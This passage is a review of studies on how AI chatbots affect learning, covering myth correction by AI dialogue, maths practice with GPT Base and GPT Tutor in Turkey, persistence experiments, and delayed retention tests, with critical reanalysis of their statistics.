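| Group | Before | Just after | 10 days later | 2 months later |
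|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue about the myth | 91.2 | 52.3 | 50.3 | 57.1 |
| Textbook passage | 92.7 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| Neutral AI chat | 89.1 | 85.4 | 77.7 | 75.4 |

The AI dialogue reduced belief most, but the average rating among people who had it never fell below 50. Individual ratings varied widely (SD about 30 points), so some people had rejected the myth while others still held it firmly.

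The AI dialogue's advantage over the textbook passage is hard to interpret. The passages explained the science accurately but did not name the myth or state that it was false. Corbett and Tangen cite earlier research in which texts that name and reject a myth often worked better than ordinary explanations. The AI addressed the myth directly, responded to the person's own reasons and let them reply, and any of these could explain its advantage. A fairer test would compare the dialogue with an explicit refutation or the text of someone else's conversation.

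Both chat groups felt more engaged than the readers and more confident that they understood their topic. People who chatted about pets, health care or firefighters rated their confidence at 80 out of 100 on average, compared with 76 for those who discussed the myth. These ratings clearly don't indicate who learned something about psychology.

### Which group moved?

Just after the conversations, belief was 36.6 points lower in the AI dialogue group than in the neutral group, after adjustment for people's starting beliefs. Two months later it was 20.8 points lower. It would be natural to conclude that nearly half the correction had worn off. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data, using all 375 participants, and found that most of the change came from the other group. A gap between two groups changes by the movement of one minus the movement of the other:

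change in gap = 6.0 − (−9.8) = 15.8 points.

Over the two months, belief rose by 6.0 points in the AI dialogue group and fell by 9.8 points in the neutral group, although nobody had corrected the neutral group's belief. The fall in the neutral group therefore accounts for about 62% of the narrowing of the gap between the two groups. That share holds only if the people who dropped out were similar to those who stayed, which is uncertain because 20% of the neutral group was missing by then, compared with 12% of the AI dialogue group and 8% of the readers.

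Part of the neutral group's fall is probably *regression to the mean*. Ratings vary somewhat from day to day, and the researchers picked each person's highest rating out of 16. That rating was likely to be unusually high, so the person would tend to give a lower one next time. Most of the fall appeared only at the later tests, perhaps because people who rated the statement twice in one session remembered their first answer. Some may also have looked the myth up afterwards.

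Whether the correction lasted therefore depends on whether belief is compared with its level just after the dialogue or with the neutral group's. Among people who had discussed the myth, belief dropped by 39 points and later rose by only about 6. But it would probably have fallen somewhat without the conversation. In the table, their belief was 34 points below its starting level after two months, and the neutral group's was 14 points below. The lasting effect of the dialogue was thus about 20 points, which is still large for three rounds of conversation.

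Corbett and Tangen also concluded that the AI dialogue and the textbook passage had converged by two months, because the difference between them was no longer statistically significant. But a difference can lose significance without shrinking, for example because fewer people answered. In the reanalysis, the AI dialogue group was 9.8 points below the textbook group just after the session, 12.9 points below after 10 days and 8.2 points below after two months. Both groups had slipped back by similar amounts, and the gap narrowed by only 1.6 points between the first and last tests (interval from a widening of 5.1 points to a narrowing of 8.2). These results don't establish either that the groups converged or that the gap held steady.

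### What would count as transfer?

A change in related beliefs is the easiest kind of transfer to look for, and both research teams measured it. Costello and colleagues found it for conspiracy theories. Corbett and Tangen found no significant effect on the other 15 psychology myths, and suggest that this is because the myths are not part of a connected set of beliefs. Their result doesn't rule out a small effect. After two months, average belief in the other myths had fallen by 4.3 points in the AI dialogue group, 2.0 among the readers and 0.9 in the neutral group. A difference of 3 or 4 points is only a little smaller than the spillover in the conspiracy experiment, where an effect was easier to detect because there were more than twice as many participants.

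A harder test is to give people a new claim with the same flaw. Suppose someone trusts a useless remedy because a friend got better after taking it, and an AI explains that the friend might have recovered anyway. The test is whether they then spot the same problem in a study method supported only by one pupil's improved marks. The reading app in Ana and Ben's case was such a test because its trial, like the one for the sports drink, had studied the wrong people. Neither Costello and colleagues nor Corbett and Tangen gave participants a new claim of this kind. Both teams asked about the same statements before and after the dialogue, and did not choose them for sharing a flaw with the one discussed.

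The most ambitious possibility is that people become better at weighing evidence in general, so that they believe well-supported claims more and badly supported ones less, whatever the subject. A list of false statements cannot show this, because it doesn't test whether people believe well-supported claims more. The four-week news study came closer by mixing real and fake items, though spotting a generated photograph is only a small part of weighing evidence. *Just the facts* found that people with more of a related trait, actively open-minded thinking, changed their beliefs more. But they had this trait before the conversation, and the result doesn't show that the conversation increased it.

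These conversations also gave people little practice checking claims, because the AI supplied the counter-evidence and worked out what it implied. Corbett and Tangen propose testing a version in which the AI explicitly shows how the same reasoning applies to other subjects.

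## Mathematics and reading practice: tests taken minutes after AI is removed

Students learn to solve mathematics problems mainly by solving them, so an AI that supplies the solutions might raise their scores during practice but leave them less prepared for the exam. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand students at a large high school in Turkey.

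### Textbooks, a chatbot and a tutor

The experiment took up four 90-minute lessons in each of three grades, or about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each lesson, a teacher first went over a topic the class had already covered. Pupils then worked through practice problems and took an exam with books and laptops closed. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and the practice and the exam both counted towards pupils' grades.

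Only the practice differed between classes. Some classes had just their textbooks and notes. Others also had *GPT Base*, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. A third set had *GPT Tutor*, which used the same model but had instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers gave it the right answer to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. On the exam, pupils who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had used only textbooks, while GPT Tutor made no detectable difference.

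These percentages look large partly because the scores were low. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, gives the averages on a scale from 0 to 1. Pupils with only textbooks scored 0.284 in practice and 0.321 on the exam. GPT Base raised practice scores by 0.137 (48% of 0.284), and GPT Tutor raised them by 0.361. On the exam, GPT Base lowered scores by 0.054 (17% of 0.321), or 5.4 percentage points, about 0.2 SD. The exam difference for GPT Tutor was −0.004.

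Pupils did not notice these effects. Those who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse than the textbook group, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better.

### Why the number of classrooms matters

Bastani and colleagues assigned whole classes, rather than individual pupils, to each kind of practice. Pupils in a class share a teacher, a timetable and classmates. If a class that used GPT Base had a bad morning, its 20 low scores would look like an effect of the chatbot, even though the bad morning caused them all.

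Suppose a group consists of k classes with m pupils each, the SD of individual scores is σ, and a share ρ of the variation in scores lies between classes. The variance of the group's average, which determines how uncertain it is, equals

(σ² / k) × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / m].

Adding classes reduces the whole expression, but adding pupils to each class reduces only the second term in the brackets. With 13 classes of 20 pupils and ρ at 0.1, doubling the number of classes would make the confidence interval 29% narrower, while doubling the size of every class would make it only 8% narrower.

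In the Turkish data, the GPT Base group scored 0.035 lower on the exam than the textbook group, before any adjustment for pupils' earlier grades or other factors. A simple test that treats every exam paper as independent gives an interval from −0.057 to −0.012, which excludes zero. In their reanalysis of October 2026, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues found the same difference but allowed for papers from the same class being alike. Their interval is three times as wide, from −0.102 to 0.033, and includes zero.

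In their main analysis, Bastani and colleagues accounted for the grouping of students into classes, adjusted for earlier grades, teachers and other factors, and estimated the loss at 0.054 (p about .02). But the usual method of accounting for classes works well only when there are many of them, and this experiment had 44 (17 with textbooks, 13 with GPT Base and 14 with GPT Tutor). Six of the 13 GPT Base classes also had teachers with no class in another group, so once the analysis adjusts for teachers, those six provide no direct comparison between GPT Base and the other groups.

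Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues therefore repeated the main analysis with two methods designed for small numbers of classes. The first corrects the standard errors and accounts for how little independent information there is. The second repeatedly simulates data in which the chatbot has no effect, keeping each class's scores together, and counts how often a difference as large as the real one appears. The table compares the usual intervals, calculated from the published standard errors, with those from the first method.

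| Compared with textbooks only | Difference (0-to-1 scale) | Usual 95% interval | Small-sample 95% interval | p, small-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Base, practice | +0.137 | 0.074 to 0.200 | 0.046 to 0.228 | .007 |
| GPT Tutor, practice | +0.361 | 0.297 to 0.425 | 0.275 to 0.447 | < .001 |
| GPT Base, exam | −0.054 | −0.100 to −0.009 | −0.124 to 0.015 | .112 |
| GPT Tutor, exam | −0.004 | −0.031 to 0.023 | −0.042 to 0.033 | .808 |

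The gains during practice are still clear, but the exam loss with GPT Base is uncertain, with a p-value of .104 under the simulation method. A loss remains more likely than a gain, since most of the interval lies below zero, but the data are also compatible with no effect. The size of the estimated loss also depends heavily on the adjustment for teachers, shrinking to 0.020 (p = .35) without it.

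The reanalysis also weakens the claim that GPT Tutor's safeguards protected learning. Pupils who had used GPT Tutor scored 0.050 higher on the exam than those who had used GPT Base, but this difference is not statistically clear either (p = .14).

The firmest result is that GPT Tutor raised practice scores much more than exam scores. It raised practice scores by 36 points, but the confidence interval for its effect on exam scores rules out a gain of more than about 3 points. The exam problems closely resembled the practice problems, and pupils attempted them only minutes later. Practice scores were therefore almost useless as a measure of what pupils had learned from the tutor.

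### Copied answers and wrong answers

GPT Base was often wrong. The researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It was right 51% of the time, used a wrong method 42% of the time and made arithmetic errors 8% of the time. If pupils really did do worse on the exam, it might be because the chatbot's errors misled them, or because they copied its answers and missed the practice.

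Bastani and colleagues think copying was the main cause. Pupils who used GPT Base most often began by asking for the answer or pasting in the question, while those with GPT Tutor increasingly tried their own answers. The chatbot's arithmetic slips lowered practice scores about as much as its wrong methods did, although pupils who followed the working should have caught the slips more often. When the chatbot had used a wrong method on a practice problem, pupils did not do clearly worse on the matching exam problem.

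However, the chatbot's mistakes may also explain some of the exam loss. On problems that GPT Base always got right, the analysis predicts that practice scores would have risen by 0.362, about as much as with GPT Tutor, so GPT Base's smaller average gain came largely from its wrong answers. The predicted exam loss on those problems is 0.035, compared with 0.054 overall, which suggests that mistakes contributed roughly a third of the loss. Neither part of the loss is statistically significant on its own. Copying is more likely to be the main cause, but the experiment can't rule out a sizeable contribution from wrong answers.

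### About ten minutes with GPT-5

For the three experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 people in the United States and assigned them individually, which avoids the difficulty with assigning whole classrooms. They gave GPT-5 the solution to every problem in advance, so wrong answers from the AI were not a problem. Participants could type "answer?" and copy the reply.

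Two experiments used fractions and one used reading questions in the style of the SAT, an American college admission test. Participants practised with or without the AI, then all were given three final problems without it. They could skip any problem to finish sooner, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

Liu and colleagues counted skipped problems as unsolved. In the table, the last column is what remains after subtracting the solved and skipped problems.

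| Experiment | Practice | People analysed | Solved | Skipped | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | With AI | 185 | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| 1: fractions | Without AI | 120 | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| 2: fractions | With AI | 308 | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| 2: fractions | Without AI | 277 | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| 3: reading | With AI | 85 | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| 3: reading | Without AI | 83 | 89% | 1% | 10% |

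In all three experiments, people who had practised with AI solved significantly fewer of the final problems. They also skipped more, but in the second experiment this difference could easily have been chance (p = .24). For the first experiment, the project page gives 73% solved without AI instead of 74%, a negligible difference.

### Who was left out of the first experiment

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably an overestimate. The researchers wanted to analyse only people who could do basic fractions, so they removed anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. But people with the AI could meet this requirement by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. The AI group therefore kept many weak or uninterested participants, while similar people were removed from the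 other group.

In the extreme case, this could explain the entire gap. If the rule had removed the same share of both groups, about 44 more people would have left the AI group. If all 44 had scored zero on the final problems, the remaining AI users would have averaged about 75%, the same as the group without AI. Some of the 44 probably solved at least one problem, so this likely explains only part of the gap.

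Liu and colleagues fixed this problem in the second experiment. Everyone first attempted three easy fraction problems alone, and the researchers excluded people who got none right, this time 12% of the AI group and 13% of the other group. The gap fell to 6 points (with an interval of roughly 1 to 12), or about one fewer right answer for every six people. The gap was similar (78% against 85%) among people who had got all three easy problems right, so differences in basic skill are unlikely to explain it.

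People who quit before the end might also have affected the comparison. Across the three experiments, the AI groups had 644 people and the groups without AI had 578. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 6% of the time, but it would also arise if people without AI quit more often and the counts left them out. That would make the group without AI look more capable or patient than it really was. In the second experiment, the similar scores on the easy problems make a large difference in skill unlikely, but they don't rule out a difference in patience.

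### Asking for answers or for hints

At the end of the second experiment, people described how they had used the AI. Most had used it mainly to get answers.

| Main use of the AI | People | Solved | Skipped | Change in solved since the first three problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 189 | 65% | 13% | −11 points |
| Hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% | +5 points |
| None | 37 | 89% | 7% | +11 points |
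| No AI available | 277 | 77% | 7% | +1 point |

The whole loss seems to be among people who asked for answers. But they chose to use the AI that way, and someone who wants to finish quickly may both ask for answers and skip problems later. People who ignored the AI practised in much the same way as people who had no AI, yet they solved 12 percentage points more of the final problems. Access to an AI they didn't use is unlikely to have improved their fractions, so they were probably more capable or more motivated from the start, in ways that three easy problems did not reveal. The people who asked for answers may have been less capable or less motivated.

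The result for hints is encouraging, but with 82 people the experiment could have missed a loss of several points. A fair test would randomly assign some people to an AI that gives only hints. GPT Tutor was close to such an AI, and pupils who used it did no better on the exam than those with textbooks.

### Missed practice, less effort or a sudden change

Missed practice is the simplest explanation for the fraction results. People without AI worked through 11 or 12 problems and saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. People who copied answers got little of this practice. One of the three final problems was identical to a practice problem, and another reused the same sum, 2/3 + 1/4, so some of the advantage may come from remembering particular problems rather than from being better at fractions.

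Missed practice could also explain the 11-point drop among people who asked for answers. The first three problems each took one step, while two of the last three took several. People without AI did about as well on the harder problems as on the easy ones, perhaps because practice made up for the added difficulty. Those who copied answers may not have improved in this way, so their scores could have dropped even if they were as good at fractions as when they started.

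Liu and colleagues put more weight on persistence. They suggest that after seeing an AI finish problems in seconds, people come to feel that working alone takes too long. People who never struggle with a problem may also not learn what they can do. The experiments measured neither process directly. Skipping is only a rough measure of persistence, because people also skip problems they don't know how to solve.

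In each experiment, extra skips made up about half of the difference in solved problems (9 of 17 points, 3 of 6 and 7 of 13), and wrong answers made up the rest. Giving up would therefore account for only about half of the loss, even if people could have solved every problem they skipped. Lower effort could have contributed more than that if people also rushed the problems they answered.

The reading experiment gives the best evidence that people put in less effort once the AI is removed. Five practice questions are unlikely to make adults much better readers, so people who copied the AI's answers should have missed little improvement. They may have missed some practice with the format, since every question asked how the writer of one text would respond to another. But people who had used the AI skipped 8% of the final questions, compared with 1% for the others. Answers given in under five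 seconds, too fast for anyone to have read the texts, counted as skipped.

The instructions may also have affected effort. In the second experiment, people without AI were told to use pen and paper and take their time, while people with AI were told they could ask it for hints, answers or solutions. Some people in the AI group may not have had a pen ready when the AI was removed.

Another possibility is that people reacted to losing the tool. The flyingpenguin blog post *Skinner's AI* describes the experiments as a demonstration of withdrawal, in which people got used to a reliable source of answers and the researchers then took it away. Liu and colleagues partly allowed for this in the second and third experiments by giving the other group a panel of worked examples or reading tips and removing that too, although this was a much smaller loss than losing every answer. The AI users knew that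 ChatGPT would be unavailable for some problems, but not when.

A short break or a few unscored problems before the test would show how much of the gap comes from losing the AI suddenly. The Turkish pupils had less reason to be surprised, since every lesson ended with an exam without AI. If their loss was real, missed practice explains it better than surprise does.

### Why these results do not show lasting harm

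Participants took their final test within minutes of using the AI, so any annoyance or loss of effort might have passed by the next day. A gap caused by missing useful practice could have lasted until they caught up or the other group forgot what it had learned. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

The Turkish experiment ran over a term but did not test retention. Each exam covered the topic pupils had practised in the same lesson, and nobody tested them on it again weeks later. FutureEd's *From the Field* reports that pupils who used AI "ultimately learned less", which is a stronger claim than an exam taken in the same lesson can support.

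In both studies, the comparison group practised without AI, and no group did something unrelated. Lower scores after practice with AI therefore suggest that people gained less than they would have from ordinary practice, not that they lost a skill they already had.

Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes a later study, discussed by Hamsa Bastani, in which students training at a game could ask an AI for help whenever they liked. Their performance gap remained weeks after the training ended.

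## Studying with AI: tests taken a week or more later

A test taken minutes after practice can make the less effective of two study methods look better. Roediger and Karpicke showed this in *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006). In their first experiment, 120 students studied two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters. They read one passage twice, and read the other once before writing down everything they could remember, without feedback. The table shows how much of each passage they recalled on a final test, which each student took after one of three delays.

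| Final test | Read twice | Read once, then recalled |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 minutes | 81% | 75% |
| After 2 days | 54% | 68% |
| After 1 week | 42% | 56% |

A second experiment, with 180 students, produced a larger reversal. Some students read a passage about 14 times, while others read it three or four times and then tried to recall it three times. After five minutes the rereaders recalled 83% of the passage and the self-testers 71%, but after a week the rereaders recalled 40% and the self-testers 61%. The rereaders had also been more confident that they would remember it.

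A later test score depends on how much people could recall at first and how much of that they kept. The rereaders' scores fell from 83% to 40%, so they kept 48% of what they could first recall, while the self-testers' scores fell from 71% to 61%, so they kept 86%. An immediate test measures only the first amount, so it favours the method that gets the most into memory quickly, even if people later forget most of it.

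Reading an AI's explanation is more like rereading than recalling, which is a reason to expect AI-assisted study to help more on a same-day test than on one a week later. But people can also ask an AI to quiz them, and Roediger and Karpicke's students studied without AI, so the effect of studying with AI has to be tested directly.

If the group ahead on the first test then forgets more than the other group, its lead shrinks. If both groups forget equally, the lead stays the same. The lead reverses if the first group forgets so much more that it falls behind, as the rereaders did. Telling these patterns apart takes at least two tests, one soon after study and one later.

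### Thirty-five minutes with or without ChatGPT

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay of about 500 words on it. The topics were blockchain, carbon capture and the gene-editing method CRISPR. Everyone received an introductory text and could search the web. Half could also use AI and had a ChatGPT account open on their screens.

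All the students then took a five-question test without help. About a week later, 205 of them returned for a ten-question test and another essay, again without help. Nobody had told them to expect more tests, and only 5% had looked anything up in between.

| Test without AI | AI forbidden | AI allowed | Gap in points (95% interval) | Gap in SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after study | 56.3% | 63.5% | 7.2 (1.1 to 13.3) | 0.28 |
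| About a week later | 50.0% | 53.9% | 3.9 (−0.2 to 8.0) | 0.21 |

Scores fell by 9.6 points in the group with AI and by 6.3 in the group without it, so the AI group lost nearly half its lead. The two tests had different questions, so part of each drop may reflect harder questions rather than forgetting. The 3.3-point difference between the drops is more informative because both groups answered the same questions, but it could easily be chance (p = .32).

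A week later, the lead was 54% of its original size in points but 75% in SDs. The main reason for the difference is probably that the second test was longer. Luck averages out over more questions, so scores spread less. If every student had the same chance of getting each question right, luck alone would produce an SD of about 22 points on the first test and 16 on the second. The actual SDs in the group without AI were about 25 and 18. A four-point lead is therefore a larger share of an SD on the longer test, so the SD figures understate how much the lead faded.

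However, some of the fading may reflect rule-breaking on the first test rather than forgetting. Students in the AI group were about 14 percentage points more likely to break the rules on that test, for example by looking up answers. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for 1.2 to 1.6 points of the group's 7.2-point lead. No one was caught breaking the rules on the second test or admitted to it, so the true lead may have shrunk from about 6 points to about 4.

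The intervals may also be slightly too narrow, because the analysis treats the students as independent even though, in each of eight time slots, one computer room had AI and another did not. This is less of a problem than in the Turkish schools, because the researchers assigned students to rooms at random and the rooms had no teachers.

The essays give some further support for a lasting benefit. In the first session, graders rated the AI group's essays 0.34 SD higher, but a detector classed 22 percentage points more of their text as AI-generated. Students wrote the second-session essays alone, so these are a better measure of learning. The AI group's essays were still 0.24 SD better (p = .08), especially in their use of evidence. Neither this result nor the delayed test score is conclusive, and because both come from the same students, they aren't independent confirmations.

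Students who studied without AI thought, on average, that it would have raised their score on the delayed test by 25.5 points, more than six times the actual gain. Students who had been allowed to use AI guessed 3.0 points, which was close to the actual gain.

### Students who asked for explanations and students who asked for essays

About 70% of the students who could use AI did so. A research assistant used their chat logs to judge whether the AI had worked with them, mainly by explaining ideas, or had done the work for them, mainly by writing the essay. The table shows the difference in standard deviations (SDs) between each kind of user and the group that had no AI.

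| What the AI did | Students | Test straight after | Test a week later | Essay with AI | Essay alone a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked with the student | 46 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Both | 20 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Did the work | 7 | 0.29 | −0.24 | 1.50 | −0.14 |

Contractor and Reyes conclude that the gains lasted less well for students who had the AI do the work. That may be true, but the group had only seven students, and the 95% interval for their delayed test score runs from about −1.0 to 0.5 SD. These students' essays got much worse between the sessions, but this is not evidence of forgetting, because a detector classed 86% of the text in their first essays as AI-generated.

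Students who both worked with the AI and had it write for them did at least as well a week later as those who had only worked with it, which complicates this conclusion. Perhaps the AI's explanations helped them and having it write for them did little harm. But students chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in interest or ability from the start.

### A gap that stayed constant

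In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) found a loss that was about the same size two days later. They gave 59 computer science students at an Australian university half an hour to complete three short programs in C. One group had ChatGPT, and the other had Google with its AI features turned off. Everyone answered the same ten written questions about the tasks immediately afterwards and 48 hours later. Nobody dropped out, but the researchers excluded four people, mostly for not attempting the third program.

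The 29 students with ChatGPT wrote better programs than the 26 with Google, scoring 89% against 69%. But they got 41% on the first set of questions, compared with 53% for the Google group, and two days later the scores were 39% and 52%. The gap grew only from 12 points to 13, which suggests that the ChatGPT group learned less during the session and then forgot at about the same rate as the Google group.

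Two days is a short time, though, and answering the first set of questions straight after the session probably slowed forgetting in both groups. Roediger and Karpicke's experiments showed that recalling something once makes it easier to recall later. The groups might have differed in how much they forgot if half the students had skipped the first set.

The questions also measured something narrower than programming skill. One asked students to recall a line of the code they had submitted. Just after the session, 85% of the Google group and 48% of the ChatGPT group could do so accurately, a gap to be expected if ChatGPT had written the line. Other questions covered general programming ideas, but no student had to write a new program without help. Bergh and Vassar also cite an earlier experiment in which AI helped beginners write Python code but made no significant difference to what they retained,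 immediately or a week later.

### The same experiment with different patterns

Whether a gap fades can depend on the task and on the comparison group. In *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps*, Akgun and Toker (2025) had students at a private university complete three tasks about data privacy. The students explained terms such as "cookies", then advised an imaginary company, then evaluated a privacy notice. Depending on their group, they could use ChatGPT, Google, an electronic textbook or nothing. They took a quiz without these tools after each task, and a reworded test three weeks after the last task.

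The table shows how far the ChatGPT group was ahead of the groups with a textbook or nothing. Negative numbers mean it was behind.

| Task | Compared with | Lead on the first quiz | Lead on the later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining terms | No tool | 22.4 points | 6.2 points |
| Explaining terms | Textbook | 16.6 points | −2.1 points |
| Advising a company | No tool | 20.2 points | 18.6 points |
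| Advising a company | Textbook | 7.1 points | 3.2 points |
| Evaluating a notice | No tool | −4.8 points | −4.3 points |
| Evaluating a notice | Textbook | −1.5 points | −2.0 points |

On the first task, the ChatGPT group's average fell from 82.6% to 65.5%, while scores barely changed in the groups that had a textbook or no aid. The Google group also fell, from 79.1% to 67.8%, so the drop does not seem to be specific to AI. It may happen whenever students can find a fact quickly and have little reason to work on it. The ChatGPT group, which had led the textbook group, finished 2 points behind it, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

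On the second task, however, the ChatGPT group kept nearly all its lead over students who had no tool. Akgun and Toker emphasise that the early advantages did not last, and point out that scores on this task did not change significantly between the two tests. But if neither group's scores changed much, the original lead survived. This comparison is not very demanding, because the students without a tool had only what they remembered from a lecture. The ChatGPT group's lead over students who used the textbook, which is closer to what a student would otherwise use, was small throughout.

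Dropout makes all these comparisons less reliable. Of the 152 students who agreed to take part, 24 did not finish the tasks and five broke the rules, which left 123. The final groups had 38 students with ChatGPT, 29 with Google, 25 with the textbook and 31 with nothing. If the groups started at equal size, with 38 students each, all 29 exclusions came from the groups without ChatGPT. Students who fail to finish are probably weaker or less motivated on average, so removing them from the other groups would make ChatGPT look worse.

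### A surprise test after 45 days

The longest delay before a test in these randomised experiments was in a study at a large Brazilian university. Barcaui, in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, gave 120 business students two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in artificial intelligence, and randomly assigned them to use either ChatGPT or conventional sources such as textbooks and web searches. About 45 days later, they took a surprise test of 20 multiple-choice questions. The ChatGPT group got 57.5% right and the other group 68.5%, a difference of 0.68 SD (interval 0.24 to 1.12).

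That is a large loss, but 35 of the 120 students did not take the test. Almost equal numbers were missing from the two groups (17 and 18), which is reassuring but doesn't show that the same kinds of students were missing. Nobody checked whether students in the conventional group avoided AI, though secret use would probably have made the difference smaller. The test's coverage is a more serious concern. The researcher gave each student one topic, but the test covered all the topics evenly, so many of the questions may have been about material a student had only heard in a classmate's presentation.

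Barcaui also concludes that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, but the experiment cannot show this because it had no test straight after the presentations. The paper's forgetting curves start at 100% for both groups and fall smoothly to their scores on day 45. If the ChatGPT group had learned less to begin with, the gap between the groups could have grown, shrunk or stayed constant by then.

### Does AI reduce learning, or study time?

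In the Brazilian study, students with ChatGPT spent an average of 3.2 hours preparing, and those without it spent 5.8 hours. In Bergh and Vassar's experiment, the averages were 16 minutes with ChatGPT and 24 without. The AI groups scored lower in both studies. Contractor and Reyes kept study time almost equal between groups, and their AI group scored higher. Study time is probably the most important difference between the studies, although the topics, tests and students differed too.

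When study time is fixed, students who save time on writing can use it for reading. At Middlebury, students with AI spent a smaller share of their time on writing and note-taking, by about 5 percentage points, and a larger share on reading and searching, by about 4 points. They also seemed to enjoy the work slightly more. Students at home may use the time they save for something other than studying.

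Barcaui tried to separate the effect of studying less from any other effect of ChatGPT by statistically adjusting for study time. This reduced the gap from 1.1 to 0.65 points on a ten-point scale, so by this estimate about 40% of the loss came from studying less. The reported interval for the remaining gap is 0.19 to 1.11, but the standard errors given for the two groups imply a wider one, from about zero to 1.3. The evidence that ChatGPT did harm beyond reducing study time is therefore weaker than the reported interval suggests.

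Bergh and Vassar deliberately did not adjust for study time, because the AI caused the difference in time. Students who finish quickly with ChatGPT may also differ in ability or interest from students who finish quickly without it, so comparing people with equal study times can introduce a new bias. A school that wants to know what will happen if it allows AI for homework should count the lost study time, but the Middlebury result is more relevant to a student who will study for an hour either way.

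### Self-testing with an AI

An AI can also ask the questions. In *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) describe a seven-week experiment that compared three ways to use AI for revision. The 89 students were taking a statistics course in the United States. They all attempted questions with an AI before they were taught regression, a method for predicting one quantity from others. They then had ordinary instruction and a first test.

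After that, the researchers randomly assigned the students to one of three kinds of revision, all with the same AI and the same schedule of three sessions. In the first group, the AI asked questions, responded to the answers and later went deeper into topics where a student's answers had been weaker. In the second, it asked a fixed list of questions and gave no feedback. In the third, students could ask it whatever they liked. At the end of the semester, the groups scored 78%, 75% and 67% respectively, adjusted for their first test scores.

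Students who answered adaptive questions scored 0.92 SD higher than those who directed their own sessions (p = .003). Those who answered fixed questions scored 0.57 SD higher than the self-directed students, a difference that was not quite significant (p = .07). The two question groups did not differ significantly. These results agree with Roediger and Karpicke's finding that people remember more when they have to recall things, even without feedback.

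The size of the effect is uncertain. The self-testing groups had 27 and 28 students and the self-directed group had 34, after the researchers excluded people who had not completed the study or followed its procedures. If answering questions put off less diligent students, the self-testing groups may have lost more of them. Scores on the first test were also almost unrelated to the final results, although the two tests were parallel versions, which may mean that neither measured individual students' knowledge very precisely.

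The experiment shows that access to the same AI can lead to quite different results after seven weeks, and that leaving students to direct their own sessions was probably the worst of the three options. It does not show whether AI helped, because every group used it. Students who tested themselves with flashcards instead might have done equally well.

### Word problems before and after ChatGPT

Researchers need records of ordinary schoolwork to learn what happens when millions of students use AI as they please, because experiments with a few hundred students can't show this. They also have to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, did this with data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, by comparing word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they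 have to solve by moving points and lines on the screen.

Their key assumption is that without AI, results on the two kinds of problem would have followed parallel trends. A general decline in students' ability, for example after the pandemic, would then leave the difference between them unchanged. The assumption would fail if something other than AI, such as a decline in reading, had made word problems in particular harder for students.

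In the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% among high school students but did not noticeably change among fifth-graders. Students also sped up on word problems in unsupervised placement tests, but not in supervised ones. This combination is hard to explain without AI.

The evidence about learning comes from a much smaller set of 6,698 answers in supervised placement tests. The odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to graph problems over the same period (interval 2% to 44%). In unsupervised tests, those odds rose by 85%, presumably because students used AI to answer.

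FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports that accuracy fell from about 80% to about 60% and describes this as a 25% reduction in the odds of a right answer, but these figures are inconsistent. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so a fall from 80% to 60% reduces them from 4 to 1.5, or by more than 60%. A 25% reduction would lower the odds from 4 to 3 and accuracy from 80% to 75%, which matches the study's statistical estimate of a drop of about 5 points. The 60% figure may describe raw averages.

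The unsupervised results clearly suggest that students used AI during tests, but they are weaker evidence on whether students had learned less beforehand. The conclusion that they had learned less depends on the supervised result, which only just excludes no change. The supervised tests also had no fixed delay after practice, so they measured what students knew at the time rather than how much they had retained.

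The practice data and the placement test data come from different groups of students, so nobody can check whether the students who rushed their practice were the ones who later did badly. AI could also have lowered scores indirectly. ALEKS uses students' earlier answers to decide what they need to practise. If a chatbot solved the word problems on a student's first placement test, the platform might have offered less practice with such problems before the second. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

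### Two years of homework with AI

The largest estimated losses come from a county in central China. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) combines a survey of 26,811 secondary school students with up to 30 months of their homework and exam records. About 80% had started using AI by June 2025. After they started, their homework scores rose by 18% and their time per assignment fell from 64 to about 45 minutes. Their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell gradually, and after six months they were 20% lower than they would have been without AI.

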